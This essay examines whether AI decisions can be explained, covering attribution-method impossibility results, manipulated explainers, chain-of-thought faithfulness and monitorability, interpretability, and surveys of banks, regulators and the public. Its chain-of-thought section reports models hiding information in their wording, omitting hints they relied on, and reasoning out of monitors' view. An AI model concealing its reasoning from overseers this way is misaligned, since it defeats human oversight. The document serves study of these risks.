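In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that some decisions of an advanced AI cannot be explained in a way that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. He imagines a neural network that uses a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. A printout of all hundred facts and every weight in the network would be accurate, but just a copy of the model. An explanation that names the two most important facts would be easy to follow, but the other 98 also contributed, and a model that used only the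 top two might have decided differently.

He supports this by treating explanation as a kind of lossless compression, since a useful explanation has to be shorter than the model and still keep everything relevant to the decision. No lossless method can shorten every possible message. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one. A method that shortened all eight would turn at least two into the same string, and nobody could tell which original it came from.

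The counting argument correctly shows that some strings can't be shortened, typically those with no pattern in them. It doesn't show that this is true of any particular model, and a model that predicts defaults well must have picked up patterns. To find out how much shorter an accurate description of that model could be, researchers have to try writing one.

Yampolskiy also appeals to Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. This argument is less convincing, because a decision that a computer has already made came from a finite calculation. Engineers can replay that calculation step by step, though they have difficulty understanding the steps.

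The argument depends mostly on the demand for complete accuracy, but an explanation can be true without being complete. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that the model would have approved her if her debts had been 15% lower. Anyone with access to the model can check this by lowering the debt figure and running the model again. If the model then approves her, the statement is exactly true and easy to understand, although it leaves out nearly everything about the network. Yampolskiy therefore goes too far when he concludes that a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable. We explain people's behavior the same way, as when we say that Mary stays at home because she is saving for a house.

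An explanation at this coarser level leaves out details that sometimes matter. The applicant can ignore the other 98 facts, but an investigator who suspects that some combination of them stands in for race needs to examine them. Yampolskiy's own example of a good explanation has a similar gap. A chess program can justify sacrificing its queen by showing that the move forces checkmate in 12 moves. That proves the move was right, which is all the player needs, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to know how the program found the move.

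Yampolskiy accepts that people can explain simple systems in restricted domains, such as a tic-tac-toe program. He worries mainly about a superintelligent system acting in unfamiliar situations. It might have reasons that no human could follow, and it could tell people convincing lies suited to what they can understand. This worry is more plausible, but it has little relevance to whether a bank can explain why it refused a mortgage.

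### What attribution methods recover

Suppose we accept a partial explanation. It still has to be faithful, and many firms rely on attribution methods to provide it. The best-known method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S, usually with values from a set of comparison cases filled in for the rest. The second bracket is therefore the difference that input i makes when it joins the group. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. In words, we add the inputs one at a time in every possible order, note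 how much the output changes when i arrives, and take the average.

Take a model with two inputs that outputs 1, meaning a refusal, only when an applicant has both high debts and a recent missed payment. With neither problem or just one of them, it outputs 0. If we add debts first, they change nothing, and the missed payment then raises the output from 0 to 1. If we add the missed payment first, the debts make the whole difference. Averaging the two orders gives

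φ(debts) = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5

and the missed payment also gets 0.5. Yet if the applicant cleared up either problem, the output would fall by the full 1 and the bank would approve her.

Now suppose another bank refuses anyone who has at least one of the two problems. For an applicant with both, the calculation is

φ(debts) = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5

and again the missed payment gets the same. The two banks would give identical explanations, half debts and half missed payment. At the first bank the applicant needs to fix only one of the problems, while at the second she will be refused again unless she fixes both. Shapley values do divide the output in a way that many people would consider fair, but how to divide it and how to change it are different questions.

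Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the difficulty is much more general. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. The method must be complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over the comparison cases:

Σ φᵢ = f(x) − average of f over the comparison cases

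It must also be linear, which means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, every input gets the attribution it would have had on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two popular methods, have both properties.

The theorem places one condition on the data and one on the type of model. In the data, the input in question must be able to vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the comparison cases must include some outside the range being studied (a single training example there is enough). The type of model must be flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the applicant's case while following straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of a reasonable size meet the second condition.

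Imagine that someone wants to use the attribution to find out whether a higher income would raise or lower the applicant's predicted risk. Call the chance of recognising one of these behaviours the sensitivity and the chance of recognising the other the specificity, each measured on the model where the test does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, however she reads the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

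A coin toss has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, so it already reaches this limit, and the attribution can't guarantee her anything better than guessing. For any behaviour near the applicant's case and any attribution, some model in the class has both. Two models can treat income in opposite ways and still receive the same attribution for it, because the attribution also depends on how they treat comparison cases far away.

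This result describes the worst case, and attributions might work better on the models that firms train. So Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one about credit approval. They tested whether attributions could be used to tell which direction to move an input and whether the model was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments, so the theorem is relevant to trained models, at least networks like these.

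It doesn't cover every post hoc method or every model, however. The usual attribution methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. Some simpler methods, which use only inputs close to the case being explained, did much better than guessing on some of the tabular data. One of these is LIME, which fits a small readable model to slightly altered inputs. On images, these methods too were close to guessing. Predicting whether they will work requires knowing a good deal about the data and the model.

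Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model and then running it many times to find out. In one of their examples, someone wants to know whether a model reacts noticeably to small changes in ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray. If the model's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs will detect such a reaction more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. Their formula gives only five runs for a single input. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs varied together, so the approach suits narrow questions better than a general inquiry into what a model is doing.

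An applicant who is refused credit usually has a narrow question. The changes that Davis and colleagues suggested to applicants answer such a question, and a bank can verify each one before it sends the letter. Lenders who use Shapley values to choose the reasons in an adverse action notice have weaker grounds for those reasons.

### Conflicting explanations and rigged ones

If two methods explain the same refusal differently, the bank has to decide which to believe. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in 2022. Some of the conflicts are harmless because the methods measure different things. For the bank that refuses only applicants with both problems, a method that removes one input at a time would give each input a score of 1, while Shapley values would give each 0.5, and both scores are correct. But a loan officer who sees only a chart of important factors is unlikely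 to know what it measures.

Other conflicts have a deeper cause. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Income and savings, for example, tend to rise together, so a bank that trains its model twice may get two equally accurate versions, one that relies mainly on income and one that relies mainly on savings. A ranking that stays the same for both versions must either be wrong about one of them or leave the two inputs unranked relative to each other. The result follows in a few lines from the Rashomon effect, the existence of many equally good models, which Rudin relies on to find simple ones.

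This kind of instability does not necessarily make an applicant's explanation false, because the explanation should describe the particular version of the model that the bank used. The instability matters more to a validator or supervisor who hopes to use a ranking to learn what drives default in general.

Developers can also deceive explanation methods deliberately. SHAP and LIME test a model on artificial cases, many of which look unlike any real applicant. In 2020 Slack and colleagues built a model that decided by race when a case looked real and by some harmless input when it looked artificial, so the explanations mostly described the harmless behaviour. An investigator who compared the outcomes of real applicants would still have caught the discrimination, which is a reason to check results.

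A bank chooses the explanation method, the comparison cases and the settings, so it can try several combinations and send a refused applicant whichever explanation looks best. Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that post hoc explanations are ineffective when the two sides have opposing interests. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise the argument as saying that these explanations are ambiguous, open to manipulation and unable to supply a unique, truthful reason for a decision. The argument applies directly to the bank and the applicant, but much less to an engineer looking for a fault in her own model, because she has no reason to mislead herself.

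Practice has not caught up with these findings. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Attribution was the most popular type, but those who used it named 16 techniques. About 53% had chosen a method partly because it was easy to use, and only 29% because rigorous research supported it. Asked about difficulties, 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Nearly a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or just assumed it.

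All the same, about three quarters of them said that the methods had helped, mostly with tasks such as understanding data and finding faults in models. The sample is small, and people who like these methods may have been more willing to answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues, among whom is Rudin, don't conclude that explanation is impossible. They blame researchers for producing new methods before deciding what an explanation is supposed to achieve. Of 617 papers on explainability from leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, 77% proposed a new method and 11% formally defined any goal for one. (They used a language model to classify the papers, and it agreed with their own answers 88% of the time.)

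### Whether a language model's written reasoning is its real reasoning

We can ask a language model for its reasons, which seems to make it easier to explain. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways this text can be unfaithful, and no single test detects all of them. The model may have settled on an answer at the start and then written a justification for it. It may need to write the text in order to reach the answer, even though the words don't reflect the calculation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words, where a human reader would not notice it.

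A common test is to add a hint to a question and check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges using it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hints, such as a suggested answer that a sycophantic model might follow. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Differences in training accounted for more of this variation than differences in size. The rates also depend on how the cases are classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

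The answers that users see were much less informative than the reasoning behind them. In a simpler keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer. The model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 55.4% of them, only in its answer in 0.5%, and nowhere in 11.8%. Young suggests that models suppress what they have recognised. They might also leave it out because answers are short, but either way a reader who sees only the answer is misled.

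According to *Beyond Training* (2026), in May 2026 OpenAI gave business customers summaries of its models' reasoning and withheld the original text, while some of Anthropic's models left the reasoning out unless the customer asked for it. A bank that built a loan assistant on such a model could have trouble getting the most informative account of a loan decision.

There is also evidence in favour of these explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked, for example, whether a patient had heart disease. Each model answered and explained itself. A second model then had to predict what the first would say about a similar patient who differed in one or two details, both with and without seeing the explanation.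 They measured the benefit as

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For instance, an explanation that raised accuracy from 80% to 86% would remove 6 of the 20 points of error and score 0.3. The 18 models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. Their explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

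But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose not to swerve, and its explanation was that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Explanations that remove at most a third of a predictor's errors are useful to researchers, but a court or a refused applicant would want to know whether the explanation in their own case is true.

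*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that a model's account of itself comes from genuine introspection. It also criticises the usual tests of faithfulness, because a language model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice, so a single run is weak evidence. This criticism makes both the encouraging and the discouraging results less certain.

Written reasoning can be useful for safety even if it isn't perfectly faithful. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Bengio, Bloom and colleagues (2025) argued that reading it could reveal some models' intent to misbehave, though they expected it to miss others. Developments since then have been discouraging. According to Davies and Bearman, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The model was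 also better than its predecessors at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, but its reasoning was still legible and informative.

One cause is that models can now solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on mathematics problems without letting it write out any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, the model solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed only those that would take about 6. A model that can do this much without writing may leave important steps out of its written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the institute's technical report, write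 that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study by OpenAI, expects the trend to continue as models become more capable.

The release of GPT-6 Astra is also evidence about demand. OpenAI released the model despite much criticism, including from a US senator, of the decline in readable reasoning. Davies and Bearman take this as a sign that reputational pressure may not be enough to preserve it.

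### How far researchers can see inside

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the parts of a network that represent particular concepts and trace how those parts combine to produce an answer, so they don't have to rely on what the model writes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic researchers in March 2025, applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of components approximated the sum while another worked out its last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one, which was plausible but did not match the process they had traced.

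The researchers obtained a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured only a small part of what the model was doing. That is progress for a network that nobody designed to be readable, but it is still far from explaining any decision a customer might ask about.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that years of research on mechanistic interpretability have produced little of practical use, and that a terabyte-sized model is unlikely to have an accurate description short enough for people to grasp. They compare AI with other complex systems, such as the weather, that scientists do not understand by following every part. This resembles Yampolskiy's argument about compression, and the same reply applies, because forecasters do explain storms. Hendrycks and Hiscott want researchers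 to work from the top down, starting with broad patterns of activity in the network, so they too expect some kind of explanation to be possible.

Moshkovitz and colleagues add a practical criticism. They cite studies of sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating a network's activity into concepts, in which explanations based on the tool were inadequate for changing a model's behaviour and did worse than simpler methods. They do not apply this criticism to research that aims only to understand networks scientifically.

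Defenders of interpretability don't need to explain everything about a model. The scan Amodei hopes for would look for faults such as a tendency to deceive, just as a doctor can find a tumour without understanding the whole body. This is a fair reply where safety is the aim, although a scan of part of a network can't show that the rest is harmless. Such a scan would help a refused applicant less, because she needs an explanation of the decision in her own case, not a general check of the model.

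### What is proved, and what the three views disagree about

Nobody has proved that a mortgage model, or even a language model, cannot be explained. The existing proofs are narrower. For neural networks and other flexible models, complete and linear attribution methods such as SHAP can't guarantee a correct answer about how a decision would change. When inputs are correlated, no full ranking of them can be both faithful and stable across equally good models. Neither result prevents a bank from explaining a linear scorecard or rules out answering a specific question about a complex model by running it again. The low rates of faithful written reasoning and the small reach of circuit tracing reflect current models and methods. Both could improve, but written reasoning has recently become less faithful.

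The three views also differ on factual questions that only evidence of what people do can settle. Do firms refuse to deploy an opaque model even when it passes its tests? Will customers pay more for a model they can understand? What do regulators accept as an explanation, and what do they do to a firm that can't give one?

The explanations that firms are legally required to give can be tested by changing the inputs they cite and checking whether the model's decision changes as the explanation implies. If most explanations pass, the claim that complex models cannot be explained is wrong for the law's purposes. If most fail, firms are meeting the requirement on paper without giving the true reasons, and a legislator who wants those reasons would have to require a simpler model.

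## What surveys of firms and regulators show

Since 2024, several organisations have surveyed firms and regulators about their demand for explanations of AI systems, mostly in financial services. Regulators worry about opacity more than firms do, and many firms say they use AI that they only partly understand. There is much less survey evidence on whether anyone rejects a system because nobody can explain it. Few surveys include a question about this, and several have sponsors with a commercial interest in the results.

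### Regulators worry more than firms

The broadest survey is in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), by the University of Cambridge's Centre for Alternative Finance, which ran it with support from Britain's foreign ministry. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the Centre collected answers from 352 financial firms, 146 companies that sell AI to such firms, and 130 financial regulators and central banks.

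Respondents chose the most important technical risks of AI from a list of eight. Of the 127 regulators who answered, 56% chose model opacity and lack of explainability, compared with 43% of 142 vendors and 37% of 342 firms. Regulators and firms differed more on this risk than on any other.

If these were random samples, the margin of error on the 19-point gap between regulators and firms would be

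1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 127 + 0.37 × 0.63 / 342) ≈ 0.10

where 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence. The true gap would then probably lie between 9 and 29 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the samples aren't random. The Centre sent out its questionnaire through partner organisations and LinkedIn, and it warns that firms already interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

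The regulators also chose more risks overall, averaging 4.3 of the eight technical risks, compared with 3.6 for firms. Opacity made up 13% of the regulators' choices and 10% of the firms'. By this measure, regulators still appear more worried about opacity, but by less than the headline figures suggest.

Even among regulators, opacity was only the fifth most common concern when the survey's list of financial risks was included. More of them chose data privacy (80%), unreliable outputs (70%) and two kinds of cyber risk. Opacity ranked ninth among all respondents. Firms named the loss of human oversight (55%) much more often than opacity.

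The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests that regulators need explanations to judge whether a firm is complying with the rules, while firms may not mind being unable to trace a model's logic if its outputs are accurate. That would fit the view that firms mainly want results, but it is the Centre's interpretation, because respondents who tick a box don't give their reasons.

In a separate question, 79% of 125 regulators called explainability and interpretability important or critical to achieving their objectives. Only 33% chose "critical", while the other 46% considered them important but not the only factor. Because the question covered both properties, we can't tell how many of these regulators want to understand a model's inner workings and how many would accept just the reasons for its outputs.

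Most regulators are also poorly placed to act on this concern. Only 24% collect data on how much AI the firms they oversee are using, and only 16% on model risk, data quality and governance. Many say they lack the expertise to monitor AI. The missing data don't prove that regulators ignore the subject, since a supervisor can still ask about a particular model while examining a bank. But regulators will have trouble refusing opaque models if they don't know which models are in use.

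Regulators and firms also disagree about accountability. Asked who should bear primary responsibility for harm caused by AI, 38% of regulators named the regulated financial firm, compared with 18% of firms. Firms most often preferred to decide responsibility case by case. Regulators therefore want someone to be responsible for the model at least as clearly as they want an explanation of it, and firms show less support for both.

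### What firms use explanation methods for

Half of the 340 firms that answered the Cambridge survey's question about explainability methods said they used them. The rest said they did not or were unsure. Of 131 vendors, 52% said their financial clients had little or no expertise with these methods.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) gives a much higher figure. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 118 firms, including 50 UK banks. Of the firms using AI, 81% used some explainability method. More than half used three or more methods.

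Several differences between the surveys could account for this. About 19% of the Cambridge firms had not adopted AI, and leaving them out would raise the 50% to roughly 62%. Many of the Cambridge firms were also small, with 37% employing fewer than 50 people. The British firms were answering their own regulators, including the Bank of England, so they had good reason to make themselves look careful, even though the published results are anonymous.

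The kind of AI matters too. Gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, was the most common type of model in the British survey, with 32% of all uses. Attribution methods are easy to run on such models. Foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, made up only 17% of uses. By the time of the Cambridge survey, 71% of firms were using generative AI, and an attribution chart does little to explain a chatbot's answer to a customer.

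The most popular methods in Britain were feature importance (72%), which ranks the inputs, and Shapley values (64%). However, a firm can truthfully report using Shapley values without knowing what an applicant would have to change to get a different decision, because two banks with different lending rules can get identical values for the same applicant.

Among British financial firms that used AI or planned to, 46% reported only a "partial understanding" of the AI they use and 34% a "complete understanding". The Bank of England attributes the partial understanding largely to models bought from other companies, which made up a third of uses. Limited understanding doesn't keep such models out of finance altogether. However, the question covered a firm's AI as a whole, and firms rated 62% of their uses as having low importance for the business. A bank could understand its mortgage model thoroughly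 and still answer "partial" because of a chatbot in its HR department.

Interviews suggest that firms may use explanation methods for reasons other than demand from customers or regulators. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020). They found that most of the explanation methods in use served machine-learning engineers debugging their own models, and few served the people the models affected. The practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues also found the methods most helpful for this kind of work.

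This may explain why, in the Cambridge results, more firms use explanation methods (50%) than name opacity as a main risk (37%). By contrast, 42% of firms named bias as a main risk, but only 30% of those asked said they monitor their models for it. Explanations are useful to engineers even if nobody outside the firm wants them, whereas a firm that looks for bias may find a legal problem. It is also possible that firms with good explanation methods have stopped worrying about opacity.

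### How explainability ranks against other concerns

Explainability gets less support the more a survey makes people choose between it and other things. In the British survey, firms rated each possible constraint on their use of AI separately, and 79% called "appropriate transparency and explainability" a constraint (16% large, 38% medium and 25% small). In the Cambridge survey, firms chose several risks from a list, and 37% chose opacity.

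Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services to banks, surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April 2026 for its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026). Many were senior staff in credit risk, compliance and similar functions. Respondents picked one of four risks as the greatest challenge to expanding their bank's use of AI safely. Model governance and validation came first with 36%, followed by data quality and privacy with 26%, transparency and explainability with 23%, and fairness with 15%.

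The three surveys questioned different people in different countries, so the fall from 79% to 23% doesn't measure anything. But it is roughly what we would expect if most firms care somewhat about explainability and few put it first. The other 77% of US bankers aren't necessarily indifferent, because a banker who considers validation slightly harder than explanation would have given the same answer as one who never thinks about explanation.

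The answers that respondents can choose from also have a large effect on the results. Fairness came last in the question about the greatest challenge, but first, with 29%, in the same survey's question about where banks most urgently needed stronger controls. Explainability wasn't among the four answers to the second question.

In response to another question, about a quarter of respondents chose "opaque decisions without human review" as the risk to consumers most likely to emerge as banks use more AI. Some of them may have objected to the opacity, and others to the lack of human review, which a bank could address by having an employee check each refusal.

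Model validation, the most common answer in the US survey, partly involves testing. In the Bank of England's survey, 88% of British firms using AI said they monitor whether a model works through accuracy and related measures. These answers support the view that evidence of performance comes first, though validators often ask for explanations too, and a bank might count explainability as part of good model governance.

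McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) covers industries besides finance. McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies on AI, surveyed about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. The respondents were responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk management or AI investment. They most often rated inaccuracy (74%) and cybersecurity (72%) as highly relevant risks.

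McKinsey also asked organisations which risks they were working to reduce. In nearly every category, fewer were working to reduce the risk than considered it relevant. This is a good reason not to treat stated concern as demand, since a manager can call opacity a serious risk without committing her company to spend staff time or money on reducing it.

Spending figures don't establish whether firms demand interpretability either. McKinsey reports that organisations investing at least $25 million in "responsible AI" have more mature practices. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, about an earlier round of the survey, counts data governance, fairness, privacy and security as parts of responsible AI along with explainability, so a company could spend the whole amount on security.

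In Wolters Kluwer's survey, 37% of respondents said the main reason their bank adopts "Safe AI" is risk mitigation, and 30% said regulatory compliance. The other two answers, consumer trust and efficiency, each got less than 19%. Respondents to McKinsey's survey thought some regulatory frameworks had become less influential. So if banks do want explanations, customers are probably not the main cause, and regulators are only one cause among several.

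### Two polls with opposite headlines

In a Harris Poll survey for Dataiku (2025), which sells a platform for building and managing AI, most of the senior data executives seemed to value explainability even above accuracy. Microsoft and the software company SAS sponsored a survey of bankers by FT Longitude, the research arm of the *Financial Times*. According to SAS's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), most of the bankers were prepared to give up explainability.

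| | Harris Poll for Dataiku | FT Longitude for SAS and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2025 | June and July 2026 |
| Respondents | 812 data leaders at companies with revenue of $1 billion or more (or a regional equivalent), in eight countries | 300 banking executives in 31 countries |
| Choice | An accurate decision that nobody can explain, or a wrong one that somebody can | A black box, or an explainable model that performs less well |
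| Result | 80% called the accurate but unexplainable decision riskier | 63% would be willing to use the black box |

The two results are compatible, because a banker can believe that a black box is riskier and still use it if it earns enough, just as she lends to risky borrowers at higher interest rates. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 43% of them would have given both answers, because 80% and 63% add up to 143%.

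Dataiku's question is strange because it tells respondents which decision is accurate and which is wrong, something they would rarely know in practice. An accurate decision does no harm by being wrong, so respondents who called it riskier were presumably thinking of later decisions by the same system, or of having to defend this one to a customer. These worries are sensible, but they don't show that the respondents would accept more errors in exchange for explanations. In the same poll, 74% said they would go back to processes managed by humans if AI got more than 6% of cases wrong.

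The question put to bankers leans the other way, toward accepting opaque models. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that they were willing to use a black box if it offered "better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable alternative". This wording lists three possible benefits and no drawback except opacity. It doesn't specify how much better the model would be, what it would be used for, or whether the bank's supervisor would object. A banker might agree while thinking of a model that manages the bank's own cash, where no customer will ask for reasons, but refuse to use the same kind of model for mortgages.

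News reports differ in how strongly they state the result. Noto (2026), in *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance*, writes that 63% "would choose" a black box, while EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports that they "would consider" less transparent AI. The second wording implies much less commitment, since a bank can consider a model and then reject it.

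The respondents' jobs may have mattered as well. 56% of data leaders said they were the people most likely to be blamed for losses from failed AI, while banking executives are more likely to be judged on returns. But banks also face stricter requirements to explain decisions than most companies do. If those requirements made opaque models unusable, we would expect bankers to be the more reluctant group, so the 63% counts somewhat against the view that companies must be able to explain a model to deploy it.

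Both sponsors had an interest in alarming results, so sponsorship probably doesn't explain the difference. Dataiku's chief executive, Florian Douetteau, said that failed AI projects could be overcome with "more explainability, traceability, and governance", which his company's platform is meant to provide, so Dataiku benefits when executives fear opaque AI. SAS sells software for managing risk, and one of its vice-presidents compared the appeal of a high-performing black box to the sirens' song. It benefits if bankers don't fear opaque AI enough, since their employers may need help keeping it under control.

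Without inventing any numbers, sponsors can influence which questions a pollster asks and which answers go at the top of the press release. For instance, Dataiku could just as well have led with its finding that only 19% of data leaders always require AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to "show their work" before approving them. If everyone answered both questions, at least 61% of the sample called the unexplainable decision riskier but didn't always require agents to show their work.

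The contrast is even sharper in the United Arab Emirates, where 72% of the 100 respondents would trust an agent to make business decisions on its own "even without explainability", according to Dataiku's *94% of UAE Data Leaders Admit They Can’t Fully Trace AI Decisions* (2025). Within the same poll, run for the same sponsor, a different question was enough to turn apparent demand for explanations into indifference.

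### Deployments that firms say they stopped

Dataiku's poll does include one figure on effective demand. Of the data leaders, 52% said they had delayed or blocked deploying agents because of concerns about explainability. If that is right, opacity often affects what large companies do, and the sceptics have underestimated its effect.

However, a company that postponed one agent for two weeks while someone wrote the documentation counts the same in this figure as one that cancelled its whole programme. We also do not know what resolved the delays. If managers approved the agents after more testing, or after an employee agreed to check the agents' work, they were asking for reassurance, and an explanation was only one way to get it.

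The same poll found that 95% of data leaders lack full visibility into how their AI makes decisions. So at least 43% of the sample lack it and have never delayed or blocked an agent for this reason. Opacity may slow particular projects, but it has evidently not kept these companies from using AI, since 86% of the leaders said it had become part of their daily operations.

The British survey gives a more cautious estimate. Transparency and explainability presumably had the most effect on AI decisions at the 16% of firms that called them a large constraint. Even these firms did not report giving up a particular model, and the cost of producing explanations may have held some of them back.

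In an FT Longitude survey of bankers, 79% named distrust of their data as a main or contributing reason for limiting the decisions that AI can make on its own, and 77% named regulatory or compliance concerns, according to EconoTimes. Those regulatory concerns could include a duty to explain decisions, but also privacy, discrimination or not knowing the rules.

Uncertainty of this last kind came up in workshops that the Bank for International Settlements held for Project Noor, which is developing tools to help supervisors examine banks' AI models. According to the Cambridge report, participants from central banks, supervisory authorities and financial firms said there was little appetite for using generative AI or agents where the stakes are high. They also said that some supervisors had not yet given detailed guidance on these models, which made banks cautious. Some firms and regulators already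 had experience with explanation methods, but they had no standard way of using them and no common language for discussing them.

This suggests that a bank may hold back a system that no regulator has rejected, because nobody will say in advance what explanation would be good enough. This caution is an effect of the models' opacity, but it would shrink if supervisors published clear expectations, even if the models became no easier to understand. In the Cambridge survey, 79% of regulators and 69% of firms chose clearer guidance as a priority for oversight.

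Surveys could measure effective demand better by asking about particular decisions. A pollster could ask each bank about the last model it turned down, how well that model had performed in tests, who objected to it and what the bank used instead. Questions about future choices could specify a trade-off, such as how many more defaults a lender would accept to have a scorecard that its staff can read. Answers would still need checking against the banks' records, because a bank that abandoned a project over its cost might find it more respectable to say it couldn't explain the model.

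## What customers and affected people ask for

Surveys of executives rarely specify how much accuracy a company would lose by choosing a model it can explain. Researchers have asked members of the public, hospital patients and people acting as loan officers about this trade-off. Most people like explanations that don't reduce accuracy. Whether they will give up accuracy for explanations depends on the kind of decision and on how the researchers describe the choice.

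### When an explanation costs accuracy

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and Britain for *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They told participants that an AI is explainable if people can know and understand, in non-technical terms, how it arrives at its decision. This definition doesn't separate explainability from interpretability.

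Participants rated how important explainability was in each of twenty uses of AI, "even if it performs accurately". On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "moderately important", the average was 3.70 in a representative US sample and 3.68 in a British one. In an earlier US sample, the median rating was 5 for parole reviews and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not clearly differ between AI that made the decision itself and AI that only advised a human. Another experiment varied the circumstances of a single use, such as allocating vaccines. People cared more about explanations when the stakes were high and when resources were scarce.

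The researchers then asked participants to trade explainability against accuracy by moving a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, participants leaned towards accuracy. They did so slightly more when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions that had made them value explanations most.

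The lean was small, however. The largest of these studies collected 6,720 answers from 1,344 people and reported a t statistic of 19.00, which is the average answer's distance from the midpoint divided by its standard error. In standard deviations, that distance is

19.00 / √6,720 ≈ 0.23

If the answers roughly followed a bell curve, about two in five fell on the side of explainability, which is a lot given that a system at that end of the slider would be useless. Nussberger and colleagues also suspect that defining accuracy in terms of mistakes made it seem more valuable. Their results show that many people will give up some explainability, but not how much extra accuracy they would want in return.

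### Patients, defendants and job applicants

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. Each had 18 members, who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI. For each use they voted for one of three systems.

| Number of jurors choosing each system | Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as human experts | No explanation, more accurate than human experts |
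|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors who favoured explanations said that people could learn from them and improve their prospects, and that humans could use them to find and correct biases. An unsuccessful job applicant can use an explanation to improve their chances next time, but a stroke patient mainly needs the right diagnosis. One juror compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won".

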